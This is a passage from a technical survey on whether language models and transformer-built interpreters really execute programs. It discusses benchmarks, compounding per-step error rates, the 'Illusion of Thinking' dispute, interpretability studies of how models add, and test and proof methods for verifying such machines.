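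This is a valid way to find the answer, but it is not execution, and it would fail on an irregular string of the same length. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot distinguish models that simulate a program from those that derive a formula or recognize a familiar algorithm. Many of the programs are public, so some models may also have been trained on them.

They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a hint of this kind, such as a correct rule for how a value changes over the run. On 12 difficult programs, it answered correctly in 26 of 36 attempts with the hint and 24 of 36 without it. The difference is too small to show whether the hints help.

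### Rules the model has not seen before

An interpreter has to follow the rules of the language it receives, however strange. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the rules to test whether models do this. They gave models programs in a small C-like language, along with a formal definition of what each symbol does. In one version, + meant subtraction and − meant addition, so 3 + 5 was −2. In another, unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual ones.

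The models were from 2025, and their results varied widely. One 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs, found the correct final values for 95% of the human-written programs under the normal rules and 3% after the swap. GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 79%. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, going from 99% to 98%, so not all language models fail this way. But the programs were short, with a median of 19 lines. On randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini scored 69% under the normal rules and 39% after the swap.

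Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked for the complete trace of each run, including which formal rule applied at every step. Gemini, the best model, wrote at most 35% of these traces without a mistake, although it had found almost all the final values for programs from the same set. The trace is a much stricter test, since one misnamed rule makes the whole trace wrong. Even so, the gap shows that a correct final value is weak evidence that a model can carry out the specified steps.

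*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tested a much less demanding task. Models only had to judge whether a program would run or break a rule, for example by dividing by zero, and name the broken rule. Open-source coding models still tended to rely on what symbols usually mean, and did especially badly when the meanings changed. The study did not test commercial models such as Gemini, so it does not contradict the earlier result.

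*Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) had models simulate tag systems instead of running code in a programming language. A tag system is a very simple universal machine that works on a queue of symbols. At each step it reads the first symbol, appends whatever the rule for that symbol prescribes, and deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front. For example, if the queue is B A E E C, the rule for B is to append D, and each step deletes two symbols, the next queue is E E C D.

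Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated 94 of 100 such systems correctly for up to 30 steps, compared with 69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26 for GPT-4.1. Wu and colleagues then ran Gemini on ten selected systems until it made a mistake on each. The earliest mistake came at step 16 and the latest at step 683.

They conclude that Gemini must eventually fail because it generates its output token by token. That cannot be the whole reason, since Percepta's transformer also generates its traces token by token, and its Sudoku run took millions of tokens. The two models differ in how often they get a step wrong.

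### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to get the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For p = 0.999 and s = 0.5, this is −0.6931 / −0.0010005, or about 693. Half of all runs have therefore gone wrong by step 693, even though each step is 99.9% reliable. Other values are as follows:

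| Steps done correctly | Half of runs have failed by step |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |
| 99.9999% | about 693,000 |

To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, a model can average only about 7 errors per 10 million steps. For a 90% chance, it can average about 1 error per 10 million steps.

The formula is also encouraging, as Sinha and colleagues stress, because halving the error rate doubles the length of the runs a model can complete. Improving accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.95% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it raises the run length at which a model has a 50% chance of making no errors from 693 steps to 1,386.

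Gemini's results on tag systems fit the formula reasonably well. A success rate of 94% over 30 steps corresponds to about 99.8% per step. At that rate, success would fall to 50% at around 336 steps, which is within the range where its longer runs failed.

### Correcting errors, and errors that come together

The formula assumes that no error is repaired. At 99.9% accuracy per step, half of the runs are still correct after 693 steps, but this rises to about 6,930 if the model corrects 90% of its mistakes before the next step uses them. Software could also run each step three times and take the majority answer, which would be wrong only if at least two attempts failed. At an error rate of 0.1% per attempt, that happens about 3 times in a million, so half of the runs would still be correct after about 231,000 steps.

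That calculation assumes that the three attempts fail independently. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, majority voting only slightly increased how far models got, which suggests that repeated attempts often make the same mistakes.

Models also tend to make most of their errors in a few hard steps, as *LEAD* (2026) found on long puzzles with the solution strategy in the prompt. If a program has 1,000 steps, of which 990 never fail and ten each fail 10% of the time, it will succeed in about 35% of runs, about the same as if every step failed 0.1% of the time. But a program without the hard steps would always succeed, and one with a hundred of them would almost never succeed. An average error rate measured on one set of programs can therefore be badly wrong for another.

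The error rate may also rise during a run, which would make long runs fail sooner than the formula predicts. If it starts at 0.1% and climbs steadily to 0.2% by step 693, half the runs fail by about step 507.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. This amounts to a program with only that one instruction. If "apple" is 3 and "chair" is 5, the total after these two words is 8.

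Most models almost always got the first turn right. But when they had to answer directly, even the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation continued.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers. With a correct history, very large models remained nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not much of a problem for them. The more errors the researchers inserted into the history, the more mistakes the models made, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were just as prone to it, but the Qwen3 models did not self-condition when they could reason before each answer.

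Self-conditioning matters less for exact execution than it might seem, because a run with an error in its history has already failed unless the model repairs it. However, it can distort measurements. If a researcher averages accuracy over all steps in long runs, many of those steps follow a mistake, so the average understates how accurately the model continues a clean run. The correct input to the formula is the chance of an error when every earlier step was correct. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measures a failure rate of this kind on trivial steps.

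In a second experiment, models received many words at once and had to give only the final sum. Without written working, even very large models could not handle more than about six words. With reasoning, the limits at 80% accuracy were much higher:

| Model (2025) | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Assuming its errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 9,750 additions. That is a very good rate for a model without a calculator, but it would have to be about 150 times lower for an even chance of a million correct steps. The task is also easier than running most programs. A model can split a sum into groups and add them in any order, as Sinha and colleagues point out, whereas a typical program needs the result of one step before it can take the next.

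### Agents with tools

Models that use tools also complete fewer long tasks than short ones, but those results don't measure how reliably a model executes a program by itself, because ordinary software does part of the work. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models as agents on tasks of different lengths. On average, they completed 76.3% of the short tasks and 50.5% of the long ones. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 22% of the long tasks, compared with the 33% or so expected if errors were independent.

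The paper attributes the shortfall to errors that follow from earlier errors. That explanation is incomplete, because concentrating the same number of errors in fewer runs leaves more runs free of errors. Something else must make success fall faster than the formula predicts, such as harder steps in the longer tasks or fewer recoveries from mistakes.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to program execution by having a model work through MD5, a standard algorithm for computing a short fingerprint of a file, in 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. The model must carry the intermediate values correctly from call to call, while voting over repeated attempts makes the individual arithmetic operations reliable. Success is good evidence that the model can keep track of a computation's state, but it does not show that the model could complete the computation alone.

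### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models fail completely once a problem becomes complex enough. They tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but almost never solved larger ones. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained an algorithm for the puzzle.

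That last result is the most relevant to program execution, since the models only had to follow the given procedure. But the Tower of Hanoi gets long very quickly. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. A model that gets 99.9% of the moves right, and writes about ten tokens per move, would do as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution | Tokens |
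|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | 81,910 |

A small, constant error rate is therefore enough to produce what looks like a sudden collapse. Such a collapse does not necessarily mean that the model stops understanding the puzzle at a certain size.

A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised several other objections, including that the largest puzzles need longer answers than the models could give. On the assumptions above, a 13-disk solution would indeed exceed Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens. But the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the list of moves would have fitted easily, so the limit explains only part of the result.

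He also noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's scoring still counted the models' answers as failures. The objection invalidates those scores but does not affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

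Lawsen reported that models could write a correct program for a large Tower of Hanoi when asked for one instead of a list of moves. This is good evidence that they knew the method. But an ordinary interpreter would have to run the program, so the result doesn't show whether the models could run it themselves. The same limitation applies to replies that give the models tools.

Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that the models knew the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, but failed while carrying it out. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the models cannot reason. It does not support the released-model claim, because an interpreter has to carry out known procedures.

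### A test that covers every rule

All the tests so far use a sample of programs, so a model could pass them all and still fail on another program. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, avoided this problem by choosing a machine with so few possible situations that they could test every one. Their proof relies much less on outside software than Schuurmans's earlier proof about a Google model, which used software to interpret the model's output and manage an external memory.

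The machine is a Lag system, which works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds the output of its rule for that pair to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. With the rule "A B gives C", for example, the string A B D becomes B D C. Each symbol moves to the front as the ones before it are deleted, so the machine can eventually read any part of its memory.

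Schuurmans and colleagues built a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules that can imitate a known universal Turing machine. They then wrote one set of instructions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that the model gave the correct output for every rule. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so its output was not random.

The result covers runs of any length, whatever program the string contains. If the string is correct before a step, the model receives one of the 2,027 pairs, gives the output that the researchers checked, and leaves a correct string for the next step, where the same argument applies. By comparison, a perfect score on 2,027 steps drawn at random from a much larger set would only put the error rate below about one in 680, with 95% confidence. Turkcan's check of Loom's subtraction is also strong because it covered all pairs of eight-bit numbers.

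The argument assumes that Gemini always gives the same output for the same pair. It would on a computer that always calculates in the same way, but a provider may run the model on different chips or group requests differently, which can change the rounding and occasionally the top-scoring token. One successful check of each rule does not show how often that happens, and even a very rare change would matter over a million steps.

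The proof also needs an unusual decoding loop. A chatbot adds each new token right after the text it has just read, but here the harness adds it to the end of a string that may be much longer than the model's context. The harness then moves the context window forward by one symbol. Each step deletes one symbol, so some rules must produce two for the string to grow. The harness does the same thing for every program and makes no decisions, but it holds the memory, which must be unlimited for the machine to be universal.

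With these assumptions, a released model can run any program once someone has translated it into the Lag system's symbols. At each step, Gemini only has to produce the right output for a pair of symbols, which a table with 2,027 entries could also do. Such simple steps don't weaken the proof, since every universal machine is built from them, but they do mean that the result doesn't carry over to Python. A Python program can put the model in far more situations than anyone could check. The models that Chen and colleagues tested got many of them wrong, even though all were newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

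### How trained models add

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out whether it executes an algorithm. They have done this mostly for short sums, which models can answer without writing out the steps.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark examined three language models with six to eight billion weights and found that they represent a number partly by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 units. On the circle that repeats every ten units, each unit is 36 degrees, so 3 is at 108 degrees and 5 is at 180. Adding the angles gives 288 degrees, the position of 8.

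A network can add angles by multiplying and adding their sines and cosines, since

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The ten-unit clock gives only the last digit, because 8 and 18 are at the same position on it. The other digits come from slower clocks and a part of the representation that grows with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark found strong signs of this method for sums of numbers below 100, though they did not work out exactly how the layers combine the two angles.

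*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, found that language models do arithmetic using many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or a result with a particular last digit. For 226 − 68, the neurons that respond each raise the scores of the numbers that fit their pattern, and 158 gets the highest total. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to recalling a memorized answer or following one general procedure.

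The two accounts may describe the same method at different levels. A neuron that responds when the ten-unit clock points to 8 would look like a rule for results ending in 8. In either case, the method is quite unlike the column-by-column addition that Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote into Qwen, and there is no obvious reason it should work for numbers much longer than those in training.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

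A model's explanation, like a correct answer, therefore does not reliably show which method the model used. Column addition, angles on clocks, a collection of rough rules and a memorized table would all give 95, but they would differ on other inputs, such as numbers with 30 digits or long runs of nines. A test of execution has to include inputs for which a shortcut and the real procedure give different results.

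Researchers can recover a complete program from a network's weights when the network has a suitable design. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers that keep every number in a separate slot. Each attention head learns to copy a value from a single position, and each small feed-forward unit normally combines only two values. They could then translate trained networks into short Python programs. Released language models store many features in overlapping directions of the same vectors, so researchers cannot read programs from them as directly.

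## What evidence would establish general program execution

The *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, Loom and the agent-written addition modules for Qwen all have perfect test scores. They can still fail on inputs that are easy to write down but were not in their tests, such as a loop with 257 repetitions, a search for a value that occurs twice, or a sum with a long run of nines. Chip designers and compiler writers have dealt with tests that miss such failures for decades, and most of their methods work just as well on a computer built from model weights.

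### Stating the scope

The claim that a model "runs any program" is hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on the limits every machine has. A testable claim specifies the instruction set, the number formats, the memory size, the number of steps and how input is supplied. For a machine like Percepta's, the claim might cover all of WebAssembly's 32-bit integer instructions, 65,536 bytes of memory and ten million instructions per run, with all input in the prompt and 64-bit arithmetic inside the attention layers. One program within these limits that ends with a wrong result would refute this claim.

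Developers also need to specify what happens when a program exceeds the limits. WebAssembly requires a program that reads outside its memory to stop with an error, called a trap. Loom doesn't check for this, and Turkcan warns that an out-of-range pointer makes attention match an unintended column, so the program may continue with a meaningless number.

The number format can change the result even when the weights stay the same. The WASM Interpreter Transformer's weights are 32-bit numbers, but its reference implementation is in TypeScript, which normally calculates with 64 bits. A large address that one implementation looks up correctly could be indistinguishable from its neighbours in another that calculates with fewer bits.

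### Auditing the harness

Outsiders can check where the computation happens only if they have the weights and all the code around them. The code for Percepta's machine and Loom is public, and Chawla and Dhiman provide the code for LM² on request. An auditor with the code can write a new decoding loop that only picks the top-scoring token and appends it, then check whether the traces stay the same.

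The code that runs the network also needs checking. According to its model card, the WASM Interpreter Transformer requires a custom forward pass in which some attention heads return the best match and others return a sum. Standard attention returns an average, so this is not quite a standard transformer, although the rule is simple and a configuration file lists the heads that use it.

This part of the audit is easier for Rivadeneira Quintero's 45 later modules, which cover five tasks in two families of models but all use the same file of layer code. The difference between a module that multiplies and one that tracks objects must therefore be in the weights, unless the file contains ready-made routines for both. A reader could check the file for such routines.

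A more direct test is to edit the weights. Suppose an auditor changes the weights for ADD so that the instruction subtracts. The program for 3 + 5 should then print −2. If it still prints 8, the addition happens outside those weights. The same test would show whether the later version of Austegard's rebuild multiplies in its weights or in the surrounding code.

An audit shows that the weights perform the computation, which every version of the claim requires, but not that they perform it correctly.

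### Official test suites

The developers of WebAssembly publish a test suite with its specification. A typical test loads a small program, calls a function with given arguments and specifies the correct result, which may be a trap. Many tests cover cases that programmers rarely think about. For example, shifting a 32-bit number by 33 places must shift it by 1, because WebAssembly uses only the lowest five bits of the count. Dividing 7 by 0 traps in WebAssembly, but in RISC-V it returns −1 and the program continues. Someone building a transformer from a general idea of division could easily get one of these wrong.

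An independent test suite, like the RISC-V tests that Qwenputer passed, is stronger evidence than a developer's own tests, because a developer who overlooks a case when building a machine will probably also overlook it when testing.

Such errors arise in the work of going from twelve instructions to WebAssembly's roughly 200, which the austegard.com post describes, perhaps rightly, as "engineering, not research". Percepta's announcement gives no result on the WebAssembly test suite. Running the suite would require an adapter that puts each entry into the prompt and prints the result with Percepta's own output instruction, which standard WebAssembly lacks. If the stated scope is 32-bit integers, the tester can leave out the entries for other number formats.

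Passing the test suite supports the construction claim for one instruction set. For a trained network, it also supports the learning claim if the suite was not in the training data. It does not show that long programs work, because the tests are short and a machine that loses stored values after a million steps could pass them all. RISC-V International describes its architectural tests as a minimal filter and warns that passing them does not prove that a processor follows the specification.

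### Random programs and a reference interpreter

Compiler writers find many of the remaining errors with differential testing, in which they run the same program on two implementations and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one implementation is wrong. The best-known example is Csmith, a random C program generator that Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described in 2011. They compiled each generated program with several compilers and compared the results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

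To test a computer built into a transformer's weights, a tester can translate random programs with an ordinary compiler and run each one on both the transformer and a reference interpreter. The tester should compare the complete state after every instruction, because the final output may be correct even if the transformer made an error earlier, such as storing 7 instead of 8 in a cell that the program later overwrites. The first difference also identifies the faulty instruction, which makes the error easier to repair.

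The reference used to check a system's results has to be independent of that system. The *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm* has a command that compares its results with the original's on four example programs. Agreement shows that the port is faithful, but a faithful port will also reproduce any instruction that Percepta's version gets wrong.

Multiplication in Loom has a similar problem. Loom multiplies by repeating one instruction eight times. Each repetition doubles a cell that starts with one of the factors, and adds the other factor if the cell's top bit was 1 before the doubling. This works if the product fits into eight bits. Otherwise, bits of the unfinished product reach the top of the cell, and the machine treats them as bits of the starting factor. For example, 64 times 5 is 320, which an ordinary eight-bit processor would truncate to 64. By Turkcan's definition, Loom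 should return 69 if the cell starts with 64 and −128 if it starts with 5.

These results are predictions from the definition, not recorded outputs. Loom's interpreter implements the same instruction, so it would presumably produce the same results, and a comparison with it cannot reveal the difference.

Strictly speaking, Loom's answer here is not an error, because the C standard leaves the result undefined when signed arithmetic overflows and so allows any answer. Much of the work on Csmith went into generating programs that avoid such cases, since otherwise two correct compilers could produce programs that give different results. A generator for Loom would have to avoid them too, and also keep its programs within 224 bytes of memory.

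Speed limits how much can be tested. A test of 10,000 programs, each running for 100,000 instructions, requires a billion instructions in total. Percepta's transformer would take about 46 hours at 6,000 instructions a second, while Loom would take almost four months on one graphics card.

### What a perfect score allows

Even a perfect score on randomly chosen programs leaves room for errors. If a machine fails on a share p of the programs that a generator can produce, it passes n random programs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is still at least 5% is

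p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 3/n when n is large. For the 112 programs that the WASM Interpreter Transformer passed, p is 2.6%. A machine that fails on one program in 38 would therefore still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score.

| Programs passed, with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 112 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
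| 3 million | 0.0001% |

The calculation has three conditions that published test suites rarely meet. The programs must be drawn at random, but developers usually choose them by hand. The programs must also be independent, so fifty versions of a Fibonacci program are closer to one test than to fifty. The weights must not change in response to the results. If a developer repairs each failure and reruns the same programs, the model will eventually pass them all, however many errors remain on other programs.

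Even when these conditions hold, the bound applies only to programs like those in the sample. If four of the 112 programs use a feature, passing all four is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% for programs with that feature. If none of them use it, as with loops of more than 256 repetitions, the score gives no information about programs that do.

Well-chosen tests can provide more evidence than random ones. Loom has 42 tests for its 22 operations, an average of fewer than two per operation. Turkcan deliberately included overflow, zero and boundary values, where errors are most likely, so these tests provide more evidence than 42 random ones, which would provide almost none. However, the tests of reading and writing through pointers use only valid pointers.

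### Inputs chosen to break the machine

Knowledge of how a machine works makes it possible to look for its failures directly. For each mechanism, the tester works out which input would put it under the most strain and writes a program that produces that input:

| Mechanism | Program to try | Result if the weakness exists |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the latest entry in a growing trace | Write to one cell a million times, then read it | An old value or an average |
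| Address scores in 32-bit arithmetic | Read neighbouring cells above address 4,096 | An average of the neighbours |
| Memory in DeltaNet tables | Store 8, count to ten million, then read it | A faded value |
| Carries from byte to byte | Add 1 to 4,294,967,295 | Wrong upper bytes |
| Loops with a preset limit | Repeat one line 257 times | An early stop |
| Learned search for the next line | Run a program with many identical lines | A jump to the wrong copy |

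The DeltaNet test needs a long delay because a short program would not reveal a small loss per token. If the model kept 99.99999% of a stored value at each token, an 8 would be 7.9999 after a hundred tokens and would still round to 8. After ten million tokens it would be about 2.9.

A program chosen to target a suspected weakness can expose a fault that thousands of random programs would miss. A fault that affects one random program in 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of showing up in a test of 112. But targeted tests find only the weaknesses that somebody thought of, so they complement random testing. They work best on compiled weights, because nobody fully knows the mechanism of a released language model, and testers have to guess its weaknesses from past failures, such as text that the tokenizer splits in unexpected ways.

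### Longer runs and larger memories

A general machine should be able to solve larger problems when given more time and memory. The obvious test is to enlarge a problem until the machine fails.

A program that counts prime numbers is suitable. It reserves one memory cell for each number up to some limit, crosses out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on, and counts the cells that remain. The correct counts are well known:

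| Limit | Correct count |
|---|---|
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 168 |
| 10,000 | 1,229 |
| 100,000 | 9,592 |

Percepta's transformer should take a minute or two for the limit of 10,000. If it used 32-bit numbers and the encoding Tzamos describes, it would probably get the first two counts right and the third wrong.

Such a failure might also come from the number of steps, which grows along with the memory. Running a pseudo-random number generator can separate the two causes, because it needs only a few memory cells. It computes each number from the one before, so a single error almost always changes the final result. If the model runs the generator correctly for as many steps as the prime counter took, memory is the likely cause of the failure.

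The lengths at which runs fail can help show why they fail. Random errors at a steady rate will make runs with different data fail at widely scattered lengths, while a built-in limit will make them all fail at about the same length. Testers should also record whether the machine stops with an error message or prints a wrong answer, since a wrong answer is far more dangerous for a user.

A scaling run supports the construction claim up to the largest size tested, and only an argument from the mechanism can justify confidence beyond that. Qwenputer's run of 18 million instructions and Percepta's three-minute Sudoku run are impressively long, but neither developer reports continuing until something failed.

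### Programs nobody has seen

A developer who knows the test programs can fit the weights to them, perhaps without meaning to. Testers can prevent this by choosing the programs after the weights are frozen, or by sealing the programs beforehand, as Rivadeneira Quintero did with his arithmetic problems. An easy way to choose them afterwards is to use a random generator. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights and names a future public number, such as next week's lottery draw, as the generator's starting value, so that nobody can know the programs before the weights are final.

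For compiled weights, new programs mainly guard against selective reporting and fixes aimed at known tests. They matter more for trained interpreters and released models, whose training data may include a public program and its output. As with MicroPy, people who have never seen the training generator should write some of the programs.

A hundred sealed programs give the same statistical bound as any other hundred, but sealing makes the conditions behind the bound much more likely to hold.

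### Proof instead of samples

All the tests above leave some programs untried. A proof that every correct state leads to the correct next state covers them all.

If a machine has few enough transitions, checking every one can prove that the model executes the machine correctly. Schuurmans and colleagues did this for the 2,027 rules they gave to Gemini, assuming that the model answers the same way each time. Exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical as inputs grow. Turkcan could check Loom's subtraction on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers, but checking all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers would take almost 600 years at a billion checks a second.

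Splitting an operation into parts reduces the number of cases to check. A machine that adds one byte at a time has to handle 256 × 256 pairs of bytes, each with or without a carry, which makes 131,072 cases. If it handles all of them correctly, always fetches the right bytes, and always passes on the right carry, it adds every pair of 32-bit numbers correctly. The lookups need a separate proof that covers every address and the choice of the latest entry.

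A proof on paper usually assumes exact arithmetic, so it must also account for rounding. Sah's arithmetic circuits, for example, decide whether a column produces a carry by comparing the column's total with a threshold halfway between two whole numbers. The decision is correct as long as the rounding error stays below 0.5. For totals up to 81, Sah proves that the error is below 0.15 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit format that many language models use, his bound is 1.43, so the proof does not cover that format.

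A failed proof doesn't mean that the circuit fails, but it shows where to look for errors. With 16-bit arithmetic, the circuits solved all 1,200 six-digit test problems in a Qwen model and 99.17% of them in IBM's Granite, which is about ten errors. With the circuits in 32-bit arithmetic, they solved every problem in both models.

Loom has part of such a proof. Turkcan proves the subtraction rule for inputs of exactly −1 and 1, and the last layer restores any value that is off by at most 0.1. The proof still has to show that no value drifts further than that during a pass. This may be manageable, because only about 8,000 of Loom's 4.7 million weights are nonzero, and they take only 27 different values.

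For larger machines, a computer can check the proof, as was done for CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. Its machine-checked proof shows that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. The Csmith researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code from its verified parts. A compiler that writes transformer weights could come with a similar proof. Its developers could instead verify the finished weights, which is easier. An interpreter needs only one set of weights, so one successful verification would cover every program it runs.

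Even a complete proof depends on a correct specification and on its assumptions about the hardware and the harness. It also does not cover the ordinary compiler that translates C into the machine's instructions.

Cryptographic proofs of inference let a company prove that a particular output came from a particular network and input. An outsider doesn't have to repeat the calculation, and in some versions the company doesn't have to reveal the weights. Such a proof would help with a harness audit, since it could rule out a hidden calculator behind a commercial service. But it would not establish that the network's computation was addition. If the network computes 3 + 5 as 7, the company can still produce a valid proof that the network returned 7.

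### What a language model adds

A claim about a language model needs further tests of whether the model writes or selects the right program, starts the machine at the right moment, uses the result, and keeps its other abilities.

The best tests separate the model's ability to write programs from the built-in machine's ability to execute them. Testers can run each task four ways, pairing a program written by the model or by a programmer with either the built-in machine or an ordinary interpreter. If the model's programs solve 80% of the tasks on the ordinary interpreter and 79% on the built-in machine, then the machine is nearly as good as the interpreter, and most of the failures come from the programs.

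Testers have to count both missed and unwanted calls to the machine. In the larger version of LM², the host made no mistakes on 30 requests for stories and 30 other requests, but the true error rate for each kind could still be as high as 9.5%. Sah's circuits never switched on in 11,134 checks on text outside their domain, so the rate of unwanted activation on similar text is probably below about one in 3,700.

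Establishing that the model uses the result is harder. Sah tested whether the model could continue its sentence after the circuit inserted a number, and it did in 98% to 100% of cases. A model trained on arithmetic examples with LoRA never did. This ability is useful, but a model can finish a sentence fluently while ignoring the number in it. A stricter test would change the circuit's output from 8 to 9 and check whether the model's later conclusions change accordingly.

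To check that other abilities survive, researchers should fix the largest acceptable loss in advance and collect enough data to detect it. Sah did this in 14 comparisons totaling 4,392 test items, and the modified models passed every comparison. Rivadeneira Quintero's combined modules left every answer unchanged on 15,845 items from five other benchmarks. Chawla and Dhiman compared continuations of only 16 prompts, and five changed in the larger version of LM². A changed continuation may be as good as the original, but 16 prompts are too few to find out.

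### The demonstrations against the tests

The table compares the main interpreters on these tests. "Unknown" means the published descriptions give no result, and "partly" means the developers did something similar on a smaller scale.

| Test | Percepta | WASM Interpreter Transformer | Loom | Qwenputer | MicroPy interpreter | Gemini as a Lag system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Partly | Partly | Met | Met | Met | Met |
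| Public weights, or code that calculates them | Met | Met | Met | Met | Unknown | Unmet |
| Independent harness audit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Official test suite | Unknown | Unknown | None exists | Met | None exists | None exists |
| Random programs, compared step by step | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Inputs chosen from the mechanism | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Met, all rules |
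| Scaling until failure | Partly | Partly | Unmet | Partly | Unmet | Unknown |
| Fresh, sealed programs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Proof or exhaustive check | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Unknown | Unmet | Met, if outputs never vary |
| A language model writes programs and uses the results | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet | Unknown | Unmet | Unmet |

The Qwenputer entries are based on its developer's own reports. The table leaves out released models that predict what Python or C++ programs print, because even the best ones Chen and colleagues tested fail much simpler tests.

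Percepta's code is public, so an outsider could resolve many of the unknowns in less than a week on an ordinary computer by running the 32-bit part of the WebAssembly suite, the prime counter up to 10,000, and ten thousand random programs. A single wrong answer would reveal a limit missing from the announcement. If all the answers were correct, the claim would have far better support than the Sudoku run provides.
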